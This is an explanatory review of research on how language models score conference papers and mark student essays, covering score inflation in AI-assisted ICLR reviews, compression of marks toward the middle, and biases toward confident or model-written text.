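GPT-4o scored human-written papers 1.62 points higher than the human reviewers had, and AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. Its scores clustered between 6 and 7 regardless of the paper's quality. The lowest score in favour of acceptance is 6, so GPT-4o's scores favoured accepting nearly every paper, whereas ICLR accepted 32% of submissions that year. GPT-4o also scored the papers that ICLR had accepted about 0.7 points higher than human reviewers did. The reviewers who used AI were not more generous to strong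 papers, so they cannot simply have been passing on scores like GPT-4o's.

The gap of 0.24 points in real AI-assisted reviews is about 15% of GPT-4o's 1.62-point gap. Perhaps about one in seven AI-assisted reviewers copies the model's score and the rest ignore it, or perhaps nearly all of them shift their own score slightly toward the model's. Either would produce the same average, but if only a few reviewers copy, most papers are unaffected and a few weak ones get a very generous score. Both explanations assume that reviewers were using something like GPT-4o.

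The confidence ratings suggest that most reviewers did not copy the whole review form from AI. GPT-4o almost always rated its own confidence 4, which is higher than the human average, so reviewers who copied the whole form would have appeared more confident than their colleagues. But AI-assisted reviewers of human-written papers rated their confidence 0.12 points lower than other reviewers of the same paper. Sharma and colleagues speculate that these reviewers lowered their ratings because they had used AI.

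The meta-reviews are further evidence that AI users do not simply follow the model. In 2025, 49% of ICLR's meta-reviews showed signs of AI help. For papers with the same average score and the same amount of disagreement among reviewers, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the meta-review was AI-assisted. However, GPT-4o accepted fewer papers than the conference did when Sharma and colleagues gave it the actual reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide. It accepted 44 (19.1%), all of which were among the 107 (46.5%) that the conference had accepted. (The 46.5% is higher than ICLR's usual acceptance rate because the sample leaves out withdrawn papers.)

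The exact acceptance rate means little, because the instructions did not tell GPT-4o how many papers the conference could take. But chairs who followed its advice would have rejected more papers than their colleagues, whereas the chairs who used AI actually rejected fewer. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. Chairs may use AI mainly for acceptances, which only require summarising favourable reviews, and write rejections themselves because these take more careful argument. Or lenient chairs may be more likely to use AI. The detector could also explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues' version learned its vocabulary from the abstracts of computer-science papers and a language model's paraphrases of them, and a meta-review that praises a paper may resemble an abstract more than one that rejects it.

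### ICLR 2026

The share of AI text in ICLR reviews has since grown. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports an analysis by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Pangram's software sorts text into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found at least some AI involvement in more than half. When the company tested the software on reviews from 2022, it misclassified about one human-written review in a thousand as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated.

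Those error rates are the company's own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides a partial check, using 58 reviews that ICLR 2026 authors accused of being AI-written. Pangram classed 86.2% of these as fully AI-generated and only 3.4% as fully human. However, the ICLR authors and the software may have reacted to the same stylistic features, in which case they would make the same mistakes.

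Pangram's top level describes only a review's text and doesn't show who chose the score, so some reviewers at that level may have chosen their scores themselves. Emi found that average scores rise with the amount of AI in a review, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers for them. He argues that if they had only used AI to reword their own opinions, their average score would match everyone else's. But that follows only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise have given the same scores as those who don't.

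Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers on language models, each of which had one review that Pangram classed as fully human and one that it classed as fully AI-generated. In their abstract, they say that the AI reviews scored "a full point higher" on average, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 for the AI reviews and 4.13 for the human ones, a gap of 0.30. (They call this 10%, but it is about 7%.) The figures in the results section are the ones to use, and the gap is close to the one that Sharma and colleagues found in earlier years.

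The gap is surprisingly small for reviews written entirely by a model, given that GPT-4o's own scores were 1.62 points too high a year earlier. This may be because many reviewers who submit a model's text still choose the score themselves or push the model to be more critical. That seems likelier than newer models having become stricter, since *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5 also gave ICLR 2026 papers much higher scores than human reviewers did, while ranking them in a fairly similar order.

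Even so, the scores on AI-written reviews predicted the outcome less well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. When an accepted paper and a rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted one had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human scores also predicted decisions better among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, so the difference is not just due to averaging over more human reviews. Area chairs may have ignored reviews they suspected were AI-written, which would lower the AI figure even if the scores were sound.

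The comments differ as well as the scores. Abdulhai and colleagues found that human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the results. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed ICLR and NeurIPS reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews were longer, and that those at ICLR said less about originality. A reviewer has to know the field to judge whether an idea is new, but can ask for more detail about an experiment after reading only the paper.

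Wu and colleagues conclude that AI help does not substantially affect review scores, because the topics an AI-assisted review mentions have almost no correlation with the score it gives. But this compares AI-assisted reviews only with each other, so the correlations would be the same if AI help raised all their scores by half a point.

### Reviewers who choose to use AI

Comparing two reviews of one paper removes the differences between papers, but the reviewers are still different people:

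gap in scores = effect of using AI + difference between the people who use it and the people who do not

The second part is the difference that would remain if nobody had used AI. Assigning reviewers at random would remove it, and the organisers of ICML 2026 worked with researchers on such an experiment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned some reviewers to a stricter or a more permissive policy on AI use, so that 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. Some reviewers with permission will not use AI, and some without it may use it anyway, so comparing the groups measures the effect of the policy, and the effect on those who use AI could be larger. The researchers also caution that eligibility may be related to a reviewer's field and seniority.

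ICLR reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who did were not typical. Liang and colleagues found slightly but consistently more AI text in reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline than in earlier ones. AI text was also more common in reviews with a confidence rating of 2 or lower, in reviews that cited no other research, and among reviewers who seldom replied to authors in the later discussion. Liang and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of this, since a reviewer who used ChatGPT and cited nothing might have cited nothing anyway.

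Hurried or unsure reviewers have good reason to give a safe score, such as a 5, even without AI, because they would have to defend a firm rejection when the authors reply. If these reviewers are also the ones who use AI, AI-assisted reviews will be kinder to weak papers, as Sharma and colleagues found, even if the model doesn't influence the score. Leniency alone would explain this less well, because generous reviewers should be generous to strong papers too.

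Low confidence can hardly explain the whole gap, though. AI-assisted reviewers of human-written papers were only 0.12 points less confident than their colleagues, but their scores were 0.24 points higher. If confidence alone explained this, a one-point drop in a reviewer's confidence would have to raise the same paper's score by two points, which seems far too much. Haste could still explain more of the gap, since a reviewer can skim a paper and feel sure of the verdict.

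Differences between reviewers could also hide part of AI's effect. Some harsh reviewers may use AI to make a rejection sound more polite. Their low scores would pull down the average for AI-assisted reviews, so AI's effect on the other reviewers who used it would be larger than 0.24 points.

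## Peer reviews written by models alone

Researchers can test how generous a model is on its own by having it score a paper that people have already reviewed, as Sharma and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The score then depends only on the model, the paper and the instructions. Other researchers have since tested more than a dozen models, with very mixed results.

### Scores that are too high and scores that carry no information

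Fichtl and colleagues, of the Technical University of Munich, report one such test in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They picked 50 ICLR 2026 submissions at random and collected the versions the reviewers had read, since later versions may already answer their criticisms. GPT-5 and two models that anyone can download, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, reviewed each paper. All three received the conference's guidelines and filled in a review form one field at a time.

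The human reviewers' average score was 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9. The models used a slightly different scale, which probably hid some of the inflation because it assigned lower numbers to the same verdicts. A borderline acceptance is a 6 on ICLR's scale but was a 5 on the scale Fichtl and colleagues gave the models, and a plain acceptance is an 8 on ICLR's scale but was a 7 on theirs.

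GPT-5 still ranked the papers much as people did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.01 for Llama 4 and 0.13 for Qwen3, neither distinguishable from zero in a sample of 50. Adding two points to every score does not change a correlation, so subtracting a fixed amount to correct for inflation would not improve these rankings.

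An editor who knows that GPT-5 scores papers 2.5 points too high can subtract 2.5 from each score. Accepted papers then average 4.8 and rejected papers 3.9. The human averages were 5.2 and 3.7, so GPT-5 also narrows the gap, but its corrected scores still help to tell good papers from bad. Subtracting 3.6 from Qwen3's scores corrects its overall average just as well, but accepted papers then average 4.35 and rejected papers 4.26. These scores give the editor almost no information about which papers to accept, and spreading them out would mostly amplify the noise.

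GPT-5 gave papers much higher scores than human reviewers did, even though it found at least as many of the relevant faults. Fichtl and colleagues used another model to split each review into individual compliments and criticisms, and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in the human ones. GPT-5 made 1.6 criticisms for every compliment, compared with 2.3 for human reviewers. Its reviews of ICLR papers contained 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human review contained 27% of those raised by the other reviewers. That advantage came mostly from the greater length of GPT-5's reviews, and it nearly disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms.

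The wording of the reviews was a poor guide to the scores. Fichtl and colleagues searched for stock praise such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". They found it in 47 of Llama 4's 50 ICLR reviews, 21 of Qwen3's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews. Qwen3 used these phrases in less than half as many reviews as Llama 4 but gave the same average score. GPT-5's share was only a little above the human one, though its reviews were more than seven times as long and so had far more chances to include such a phrase. Llama 4's praise was sometimes extreme. In a separate test on papers from *Nature Communications*, one of its reviews ended with 64 short compliments in a row.

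### Weak papers gain the most

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, on 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. To keep the scores realistic, they told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, one that all of its human reviewers had given that score. GPT-5-mini still gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from the human reviewers.

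Weak papers got most of the increase. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 scored 2.48 points higher with GPT-5-mini, while those with a human average of 7.5 scored 0.34 points lower. Part of this pattern is due to luck, because some papers with very low averages had unusually harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer would probably rate them higher. But luck should roughly cancel out over the whole sample, so it does not explain why the overall average rose by more than a point.

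Zhu and colleagues also report that 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers would have passed on GPT-5-mini's scores. That number depends on a generous pass mark of 5, which at ICLR meant just below the bar for acceptance. A paper failed only if the model gave it a 1 or a 3. A pass mark of 6 would be fairer. GPT-5-mini gave 5 or less to about 18% of the ICLR papers, or roughly 180. Even if all of those were rejected papers, about 320 of the 500 rejected papers would still have passed.

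Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked more closely at strong papers, using newer models. Their sample was 300 papers from ICLR 2026: 100 that the conference rejected, 100 that it accepted as posters, and 100 that it selected for a talk, or "oral", an honour that went to fewer than one submission in fifty. They matched the three groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision from the papers and used ICLR's own scale, on which reviewers can give only even numbers from 0 to 10. These are the median scores:

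| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini's medians are two points higher than the other two models' in every column. That difference is almost entirely inflation and is easy to subtract. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but were harsher on orals. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters.

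Human reviewers had two advantages in separating orals from posters. Their score for each paper is an average of several people's, so it can fall between 6 and 8, while a single model review can only give one or the other. ICLR's organisers also saw the human scores before choosing the orals, so those scores were bound to predict the choice to some extent. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that the models may recognise excellent work even if their picks differ from the conference's. But a committee using one of these models to pick the best 2% of submissions would get little help from its scores, even if their average was exactly right.

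### Strict instructions lower the scores

Zhu and colleagues tried two other sets of instructions on the ICLR papers. Without the example papers, GPT-5-mini gave two-thirds of the submissions an 8 and averaged about 7.3, compared with about 6.8 when it had the examples. They then told it to act as the most critical member of a leading conference's committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The average dropped to about 5.8, close to what human reviewers give.

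The strict instructions removed most of the inflation, but 73% of the papers now had a score of 6. The share with an 8 fell from half to 7%, and the share with a 3 rose only from 3% to 7%. An organiser who checked only the average would conclude that the problem was solved, although the scores no longer distinguished most of the papers from one another.

Strict instructions may also explain why one study found models harsher than people. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (2025), Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had three older models review 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, half of which had been accepted. They told the models to be rigorous, to keep to the conference's acceptance rate and to reject outright any paper that was unsound, badly presented or unoriginal. On the ICLR papers, human reviewers' scores averaged 5.70, compared with 5.53 for GPT-4o mini,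 4.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.38 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The human scores date from after the papers' authors had replied to the reviews, and reviewers may have raised their scores by then, so the models may have been less harsh than these figures suggest.

The lower scores did not distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones any better. Bonifazi and colleagues compared the two groups' scores for each model, conference and year. In 15 of the 24 comparisons, the model's scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the human scores did in all eight conference years. Each group had only 25 papers, so the tests could have missed modest differences. At NeurIPS, the two Gemini models' scores were slightly more spread out than the human averages, so a wide spread does not guarantee that scores reflect quality.

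Some models respond much less to instructions. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a fairly strict prompt that told models not to give vague sections undeserved benefit of the doubt. When they removed that warning, the reviewing criteria and the definitions of the scores, the average score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to 126 reworded papers rose only from 4.3 to between 4.4 and 4.5. With the barest instructions, it was 4.7. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they never asked for extreme severity, so the two tests are not a direct comparison of the models.

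### Too much agreement

A conference asks several people to review each paper partly because their mistakes tend to cancel out, which works less well if they make the same mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Baumann and colleagues argue that model reviewers agree too much to replace a panel of people. They had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The models' average scores were 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores, so much of what the models agreed on was something human reviewers did not reward.

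A standard formula gives the cost of shared mistakes. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* reviews are as useful as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three reviews are worth 1.5 independent reviews, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because the 0.49 that Baumann and colleagues measured is a correlation between scores, which partly reflects real differences between papers. Averaging also doesn't remove inflation that all the reviewers share.

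The correlation of 0.15 with human scores that Baumann and colleagues found is far below the 0.62 that Fichtl and colleagues found for GPT-5. Both samples are small, and the teams built their reviewers differently, with Baumann and colleagues using ready-made reviewing agents. A model's name alone is therefore not enough to predict how well it will rank papers.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the comments in model reviews were more alike than those in human reviews. They measured similarity with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording. Pairs of model reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for pairs of human reviews. The models also repeated themselves across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers,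 whereas even the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. One person who reviewed 60 papers would repeat a few phrases too, but conferences divide their papers among thousands of people.

The effect was much weaker in reviews that people had submitted. Across different papers, the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all the others. The people who submitted the AI-generated reviews presumably used different models and prompts, and some may have edited the results. A conference that ran one model with one prompt on every paper would lose that variety.

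### Papers that models wrote

Sharma and colleagues found no clear sign that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers, but there is some evidence that models favour AI-written papers when they do the whole review. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, collected 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the models made up their results, with improvements no larger than those in the matching human paper. On average, GPT-5.5 scored the model-written papers 0.33 points higher than the human ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.17 points higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14 points higher. A preference for work by their own model family does not fully explain this, since GPT-5.5 showed the largest gap and DeepSeek models wrote the papers.

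Li and colleagues checked these scores against human opinion using the 15 pairs in which the models had most favoured the model-written paper. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them, and two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the rest ties. A difference this small could easily happen by chance if people had no preference. The pairs were also those in which the models were most likely to have made a mistake. The check therefore supports the claim that people did not share the models' strong preference in these cases, but it can't be used to estimate how much the models overrated the other 85 papers.

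Style could explain part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using the AI reviews those papers had received, and AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher. The rewriting added no new research, but clearer writing can be a real improvement, and reviewers are supposed to reward it.

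Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, trying to change the tone but not the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Its average score was 4.68 for the originals, 4.58 for the confident versions and 4.17 for the cautious ones, so it mostly penalised caution rather than rewarding confidence. Scientists who carefully state the limits of their findings would get lower scores from such a reviewer, although their research is no weaker.

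Models may also be harsher on papers about bad news. Li and colleagues matched papers about the failures and risks of AI with papers that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The three models scored the papers about failures and risks between 0.31 and 0.48 points lower. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is training models to give positive answers, but they did not test this. If they are right, such training does not make a model generous to everyone, and can lower the scores it gives to work with a negative message.

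### How much depends on the model and the prompt

This table compares the average scores that human reviewers and models gave to the same papers. For Bonifazi and colleagues, it covers only the ICLR papers. The tests used different scales and samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | Model | Human average | Model average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.7 | 4.4 | −1.3 |
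| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7 | 4.5 | −1.2 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 5.7 | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.7 | +0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.4 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 6.9 | +1.2 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude | 4.3 | 6.1 | +1.8 |
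| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | +2.5 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | +3.0 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |

The gaps range from more than a point too low to more than three points too high, so language models do not all inflate scores. Some models' scores hardly depend on the prompt. Qwen3-VL, for example, averaged 7.9 with Fichtl and colleagues' instructions and 8.0 with the stricter ones that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used. The set-up matters much more for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored rejected papers about two points too high in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test, but was only a quarter of a point above the human average in Li and colleagues' test. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since a reviewer limited to even numbers can only change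 a score in steps of two points.

GPT-5.5 matched the human average in Li and colleagues' test, but it averaged 3.55 on Macharla Vasu and colleagues' 504 papers, half of which ICLR had accepted. Judging by the human scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, human reviewers would have averaged about 4.4 on a similar mix of accepted and rejected papers. With a strict enough prompt, a recent model can score papers lower than people do.

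Compression is more consistent across the tests, though it also varies between models. In the best result for a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average of a paper's other human reviewers than a single human reviewer's score was. But a reviewer who avoids extreme scores can more easily stay close to the average, and Claude did less well at predicting decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The AI-written reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026 did equally well, while human reviews reached 82%, with the advantage that area chairs read them before deciding.

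None of these tests covers the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Results for older models are weak evidence of how these would score papers, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.5 points too high and its GPT-5.5 showed no inflation, in tests with different prompts. Nearly all the scores also come from two machine-learning conferences, where the reviewer has the complete work to read and no personal relationship with its authors.

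## Grades and comments on student work

A student's essay receives a mark and comments, which can differ in tone and have different readers. A teacher can write "great start" in the margin and still give the essay 45 out of 100. The comment encourages the student and misleads no one else, because universities and employers see only the mark. A model can also give low marks with kind comments, so its kind comments don't prove that its marks are too high.

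### Marks for university essays

Kay and colleagues used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each of which an academic had already marked against seven criteria. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant then marked the essays under four sets of instructions. Cardiff University reports that ChatGPT's average was higher than the human average in all but one case. The largest gap between averages was 16.1 marks out of 100, and the largest gap on a single essay was 40. Chance variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 40, because when ChatGPT marked the same essay five times, its marks for each criterion typically varied by only about five. The overall marks, which combine the seven criteria, were often fairly close to the human ones on average, but ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays higher than the academics did and strong essays lower.

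The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a larger test from May 2026. A team led by Cambridge psychologists had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities. They tried a range of prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one for each model. The most detailed prompts included the full marking criteria and the expected distribution of marks.

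British universities group marks into degree classes: 70 or more is a first, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second and 40 to 49 a third. OpRaise's full report, *AI in University Assessment*, found that AI and human markers agreed on the class for between 35% and 65% of essays. The three models' combined mark matched the human class for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan.

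The researchers suspect that the models did best at Cambridge because its marks covered the narrowest range. If most essays deserve an upper second, a marker who gives nearly everyone an upper second will usually be right. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models also ranked the Cambridge essays most accurately, and a narrow range of marks would normally lower the correlation between human and AI rankings. That correlation was 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

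All three models marked the best essays too low and the worst too high. Combining their marks did not correct this, because those marks agreed with one another much more than with the human markers' marks.

### One rule, two students

In the Cambridge-led study, an essay that human markers had given 75 got several marks less from each model on average, and an essay they had given 50 got several marks more. Models and humans agreed, on average, at around 60. Suppose that a model agrees with a human marker exactly at 60 and shrinks every distance from 60 by two-fifths:

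model's mark = 60 + 0.6 × (human mark − 60)

| | Human mark | Model's mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 75 (first) | 69 (upper second) | −6 |
| Weak essay | 50 (lower second) | 54 (lower second) | +4 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.5 | −1 |

The model applied the same rule to both essays, and the average mark hardly changed. But the student who wrote the strong essay lost a first and will think the model was harsh, while the student who wrote the weak one will think it was generous.

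The same rule can make a model look lenient or harsh, depending on whose essays researchers give it. If human graders gave a class an average of 55, the model's average would be 57, but if they gave it 68, the model's would be 64.8. Two studies that report only averages can therefore contradict each other even if their models behave identically. The effect also depends on the score at which the model and human graders agree. In AI-assisted reviews at ICLR, that score was near the top of the range, so weak papers gained and strong ones lost almost nothing.

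As with the scores for papers, luck explains part of this pattern, because the essays with the highest marks are more likely to have had a generous marker and those with the lowest a harsh one. This must have affected the results of Kay and colleagues, who chose essays to span the range of marks from a single marker. The essays in the Cambridge-led study had moderated marks, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

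Luck also widens the spread of human marks. OpRaise gave each model a compression score, where 1 means its marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. Suppose two human markers' marks have a correlation of 0.6. The spread of true quality is then about 77% (the square root of 0.6) as wide as the spread of one marker's marks. If the score compares standard deviations, a flawless marker would get about 0.77. On these assumptions, the model that scored 0.82 did not compress its marks at all, but the one that scored 0.47 compressed them a great deal.

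Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, kept chance errors in human scoring from biasing the comparison. He used four sets of American school essays that two trained people had scored independently. He grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's, whose chance errors did not affect the grouping. In two sets, all eleven models still pulled scores toward the middle. A third set showed no compression, and in the fourth, which contained long narratives, the models scored strong essays more generously than weak ones. Compression is therefore real, but it depends on the kind of essay.

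### Models that mark harder than teachers

On all four sets of those American essays, each of the eleven models gave lower average scores than the human raters. The average shortfall across the sets ranged from 12% of the scale for the most lenient model to 31% for the harshest. The two human raters differed from each other by only about 1%.

Sunkavalli also had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were stricter than the human markers. The exception, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may not reflect the exam's official standard, but that would not affect the 219-point gap between the two models. All twelve ranked the essays about equally well (their correlations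 with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56), so a school that chose a model for its ranking ability would not know how severe it was.

Newer versions of a model sometimes gave higher scores than their predecessors and sometimes lower ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite. A school that upgraded its software between two terms could mistake the resulting shift in scores for a change in its students' work.

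These models could be harsh on average and still favour weak work. On the Brazilian essays, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the human markers had, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, though Sunkavalli points out that luck exaggerates both figures. The point of agreement in the rule above was low on the scale, so most students were above it and lost marks.

Other researchers have also found models that grade harshly. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on about 5,300 essays by American school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the GPT models, was also the harshest of them. On one set of school essays with a scale from 0 to 12, its scores differed from the human scores by about 4.6 points on average and clustered toward the bottom. GPT-5 mini's scores differed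 from the human scores by about two points, and two human raters differed from each other by about one. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also reports that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score below human raters.

In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), most models marked student work lower than teaching assistants did, especially on the hardest items. One model, Gemma 3 27B, gave too much credit on those items. Developers of commercial chat models normally use preference training, so these results count against the idea that such training makes models generous to everyone they evaluate.

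### Vague scales and exact ones

Vague marking criteria may explain some of the compression of marks. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, Kay and colleagues suggest that models may not reliably distinguish "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", and might predict extreme marks better if each range had a clearly distinct description.

A small medical study fits this explanation. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician assessed 12 medical students who had each interviewed an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The first checklist had 55 yes-or-no items on whether the student had obtained particular information. The physician ticked 36 on average, GPT-4o 35 and Gemini 36. Another 19 items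 covered the student's diagnosis, treatment plan and advice, which take more judgement to assess. The physician ticked 13 of those and each model 14.

The averages were close on both checklists, but the models agreed with the physician less on individual items in the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, each model scored 0.89 on the first checklist and between 0.62 and 0.64 on the second. Questions such as whether a student asked about family history leave little room for generosity. With 12 students and one physician, though, the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

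Giving a model better information about the scale does not always make it use the full range. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o an example essay for each score from 1 to 6 and told it what percentage of essays received each one. It then scored about 5,200 American school essays, mostly as 3s and 4s, and never gave a 6. By the figures in the prompt, only about 0.6% of the essays, or roughly 30, deserved a 6, so the missing 6s matter less than the shortage of 1s, 2s and 5s. GPT-4o's average score was close to the human average.

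Asking for strictness does not always work either. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a slightly firmer instruction not to be lenient did not meaningfully change GPT-4.1's marks. Zhu and colleagues' much harsher prompt did lower GPT-5-mini's scores for papers, so the first instruction may have been too mild. Retrieving reference material before marking seems more promising. *MADRAG* (2026) tested models on essays that a human rater had given the highest or lowest possible score. Retrieval reduced the models' preference for middle scores more than having several models debate the mark did.

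### Short essays and small mistakes

Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and people disagreed most. Many of the essays that the models overrated were readable but short, with little support for their claims. Human raters gave them very low scores, while the models often gave some credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker flagged, and the models often marked these essays down for mistakes that the human raters had let pass. Mathew and colleagues suspect that people forgive small errors when an argument is well developed, but say that existing data cannot settle the question.

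This could explain some of the compression, since a long, ambitious essay has more places to go wrong than a short one. But the evidence is mixed on whether models undervalue length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, human scores for one set of American school essays correlated with length at 0.71, while scores from Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.47. OpRaise found the opposite in university essays. AI marks rose with length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while human marks had almost no relationship with any of them.

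The difference may come from the human markers. In a timed school test, length is a fair sign of how much a pupil had to say. University essays usually have a word limit, so length is a poor guide to quality. A model that gave length a moderate weight everywhere would seem to undervalue it in schools and overvalue it in universities.

Models can also penalise style that has little to do with the argument. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays lower marks when the wording was informal or sounded non-native, but did not do this for mathematics or programming answers. The mathematics result is weak evidence of fairness, because both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks.

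### Comments that always find a fault

When a model writes both the mark and the comments, the two usually agree. Mathew and colleagues used a separate program to classify the model's remarks about qualities such as content and organisation as praise or criticism. On essays by learners of English, criticism became rarer as the model's own score rose, and praise often appeared for more than 80% of the highest-scoring essays. The link was weaker for word choice and sentence fluency in school essays. A model that overrates a weak essay will therefore probably overpraise it too. These results are weaker evidence for cases where a teacher decides the mark and asks the model only for comments, because the model might have given the essay a different mark.

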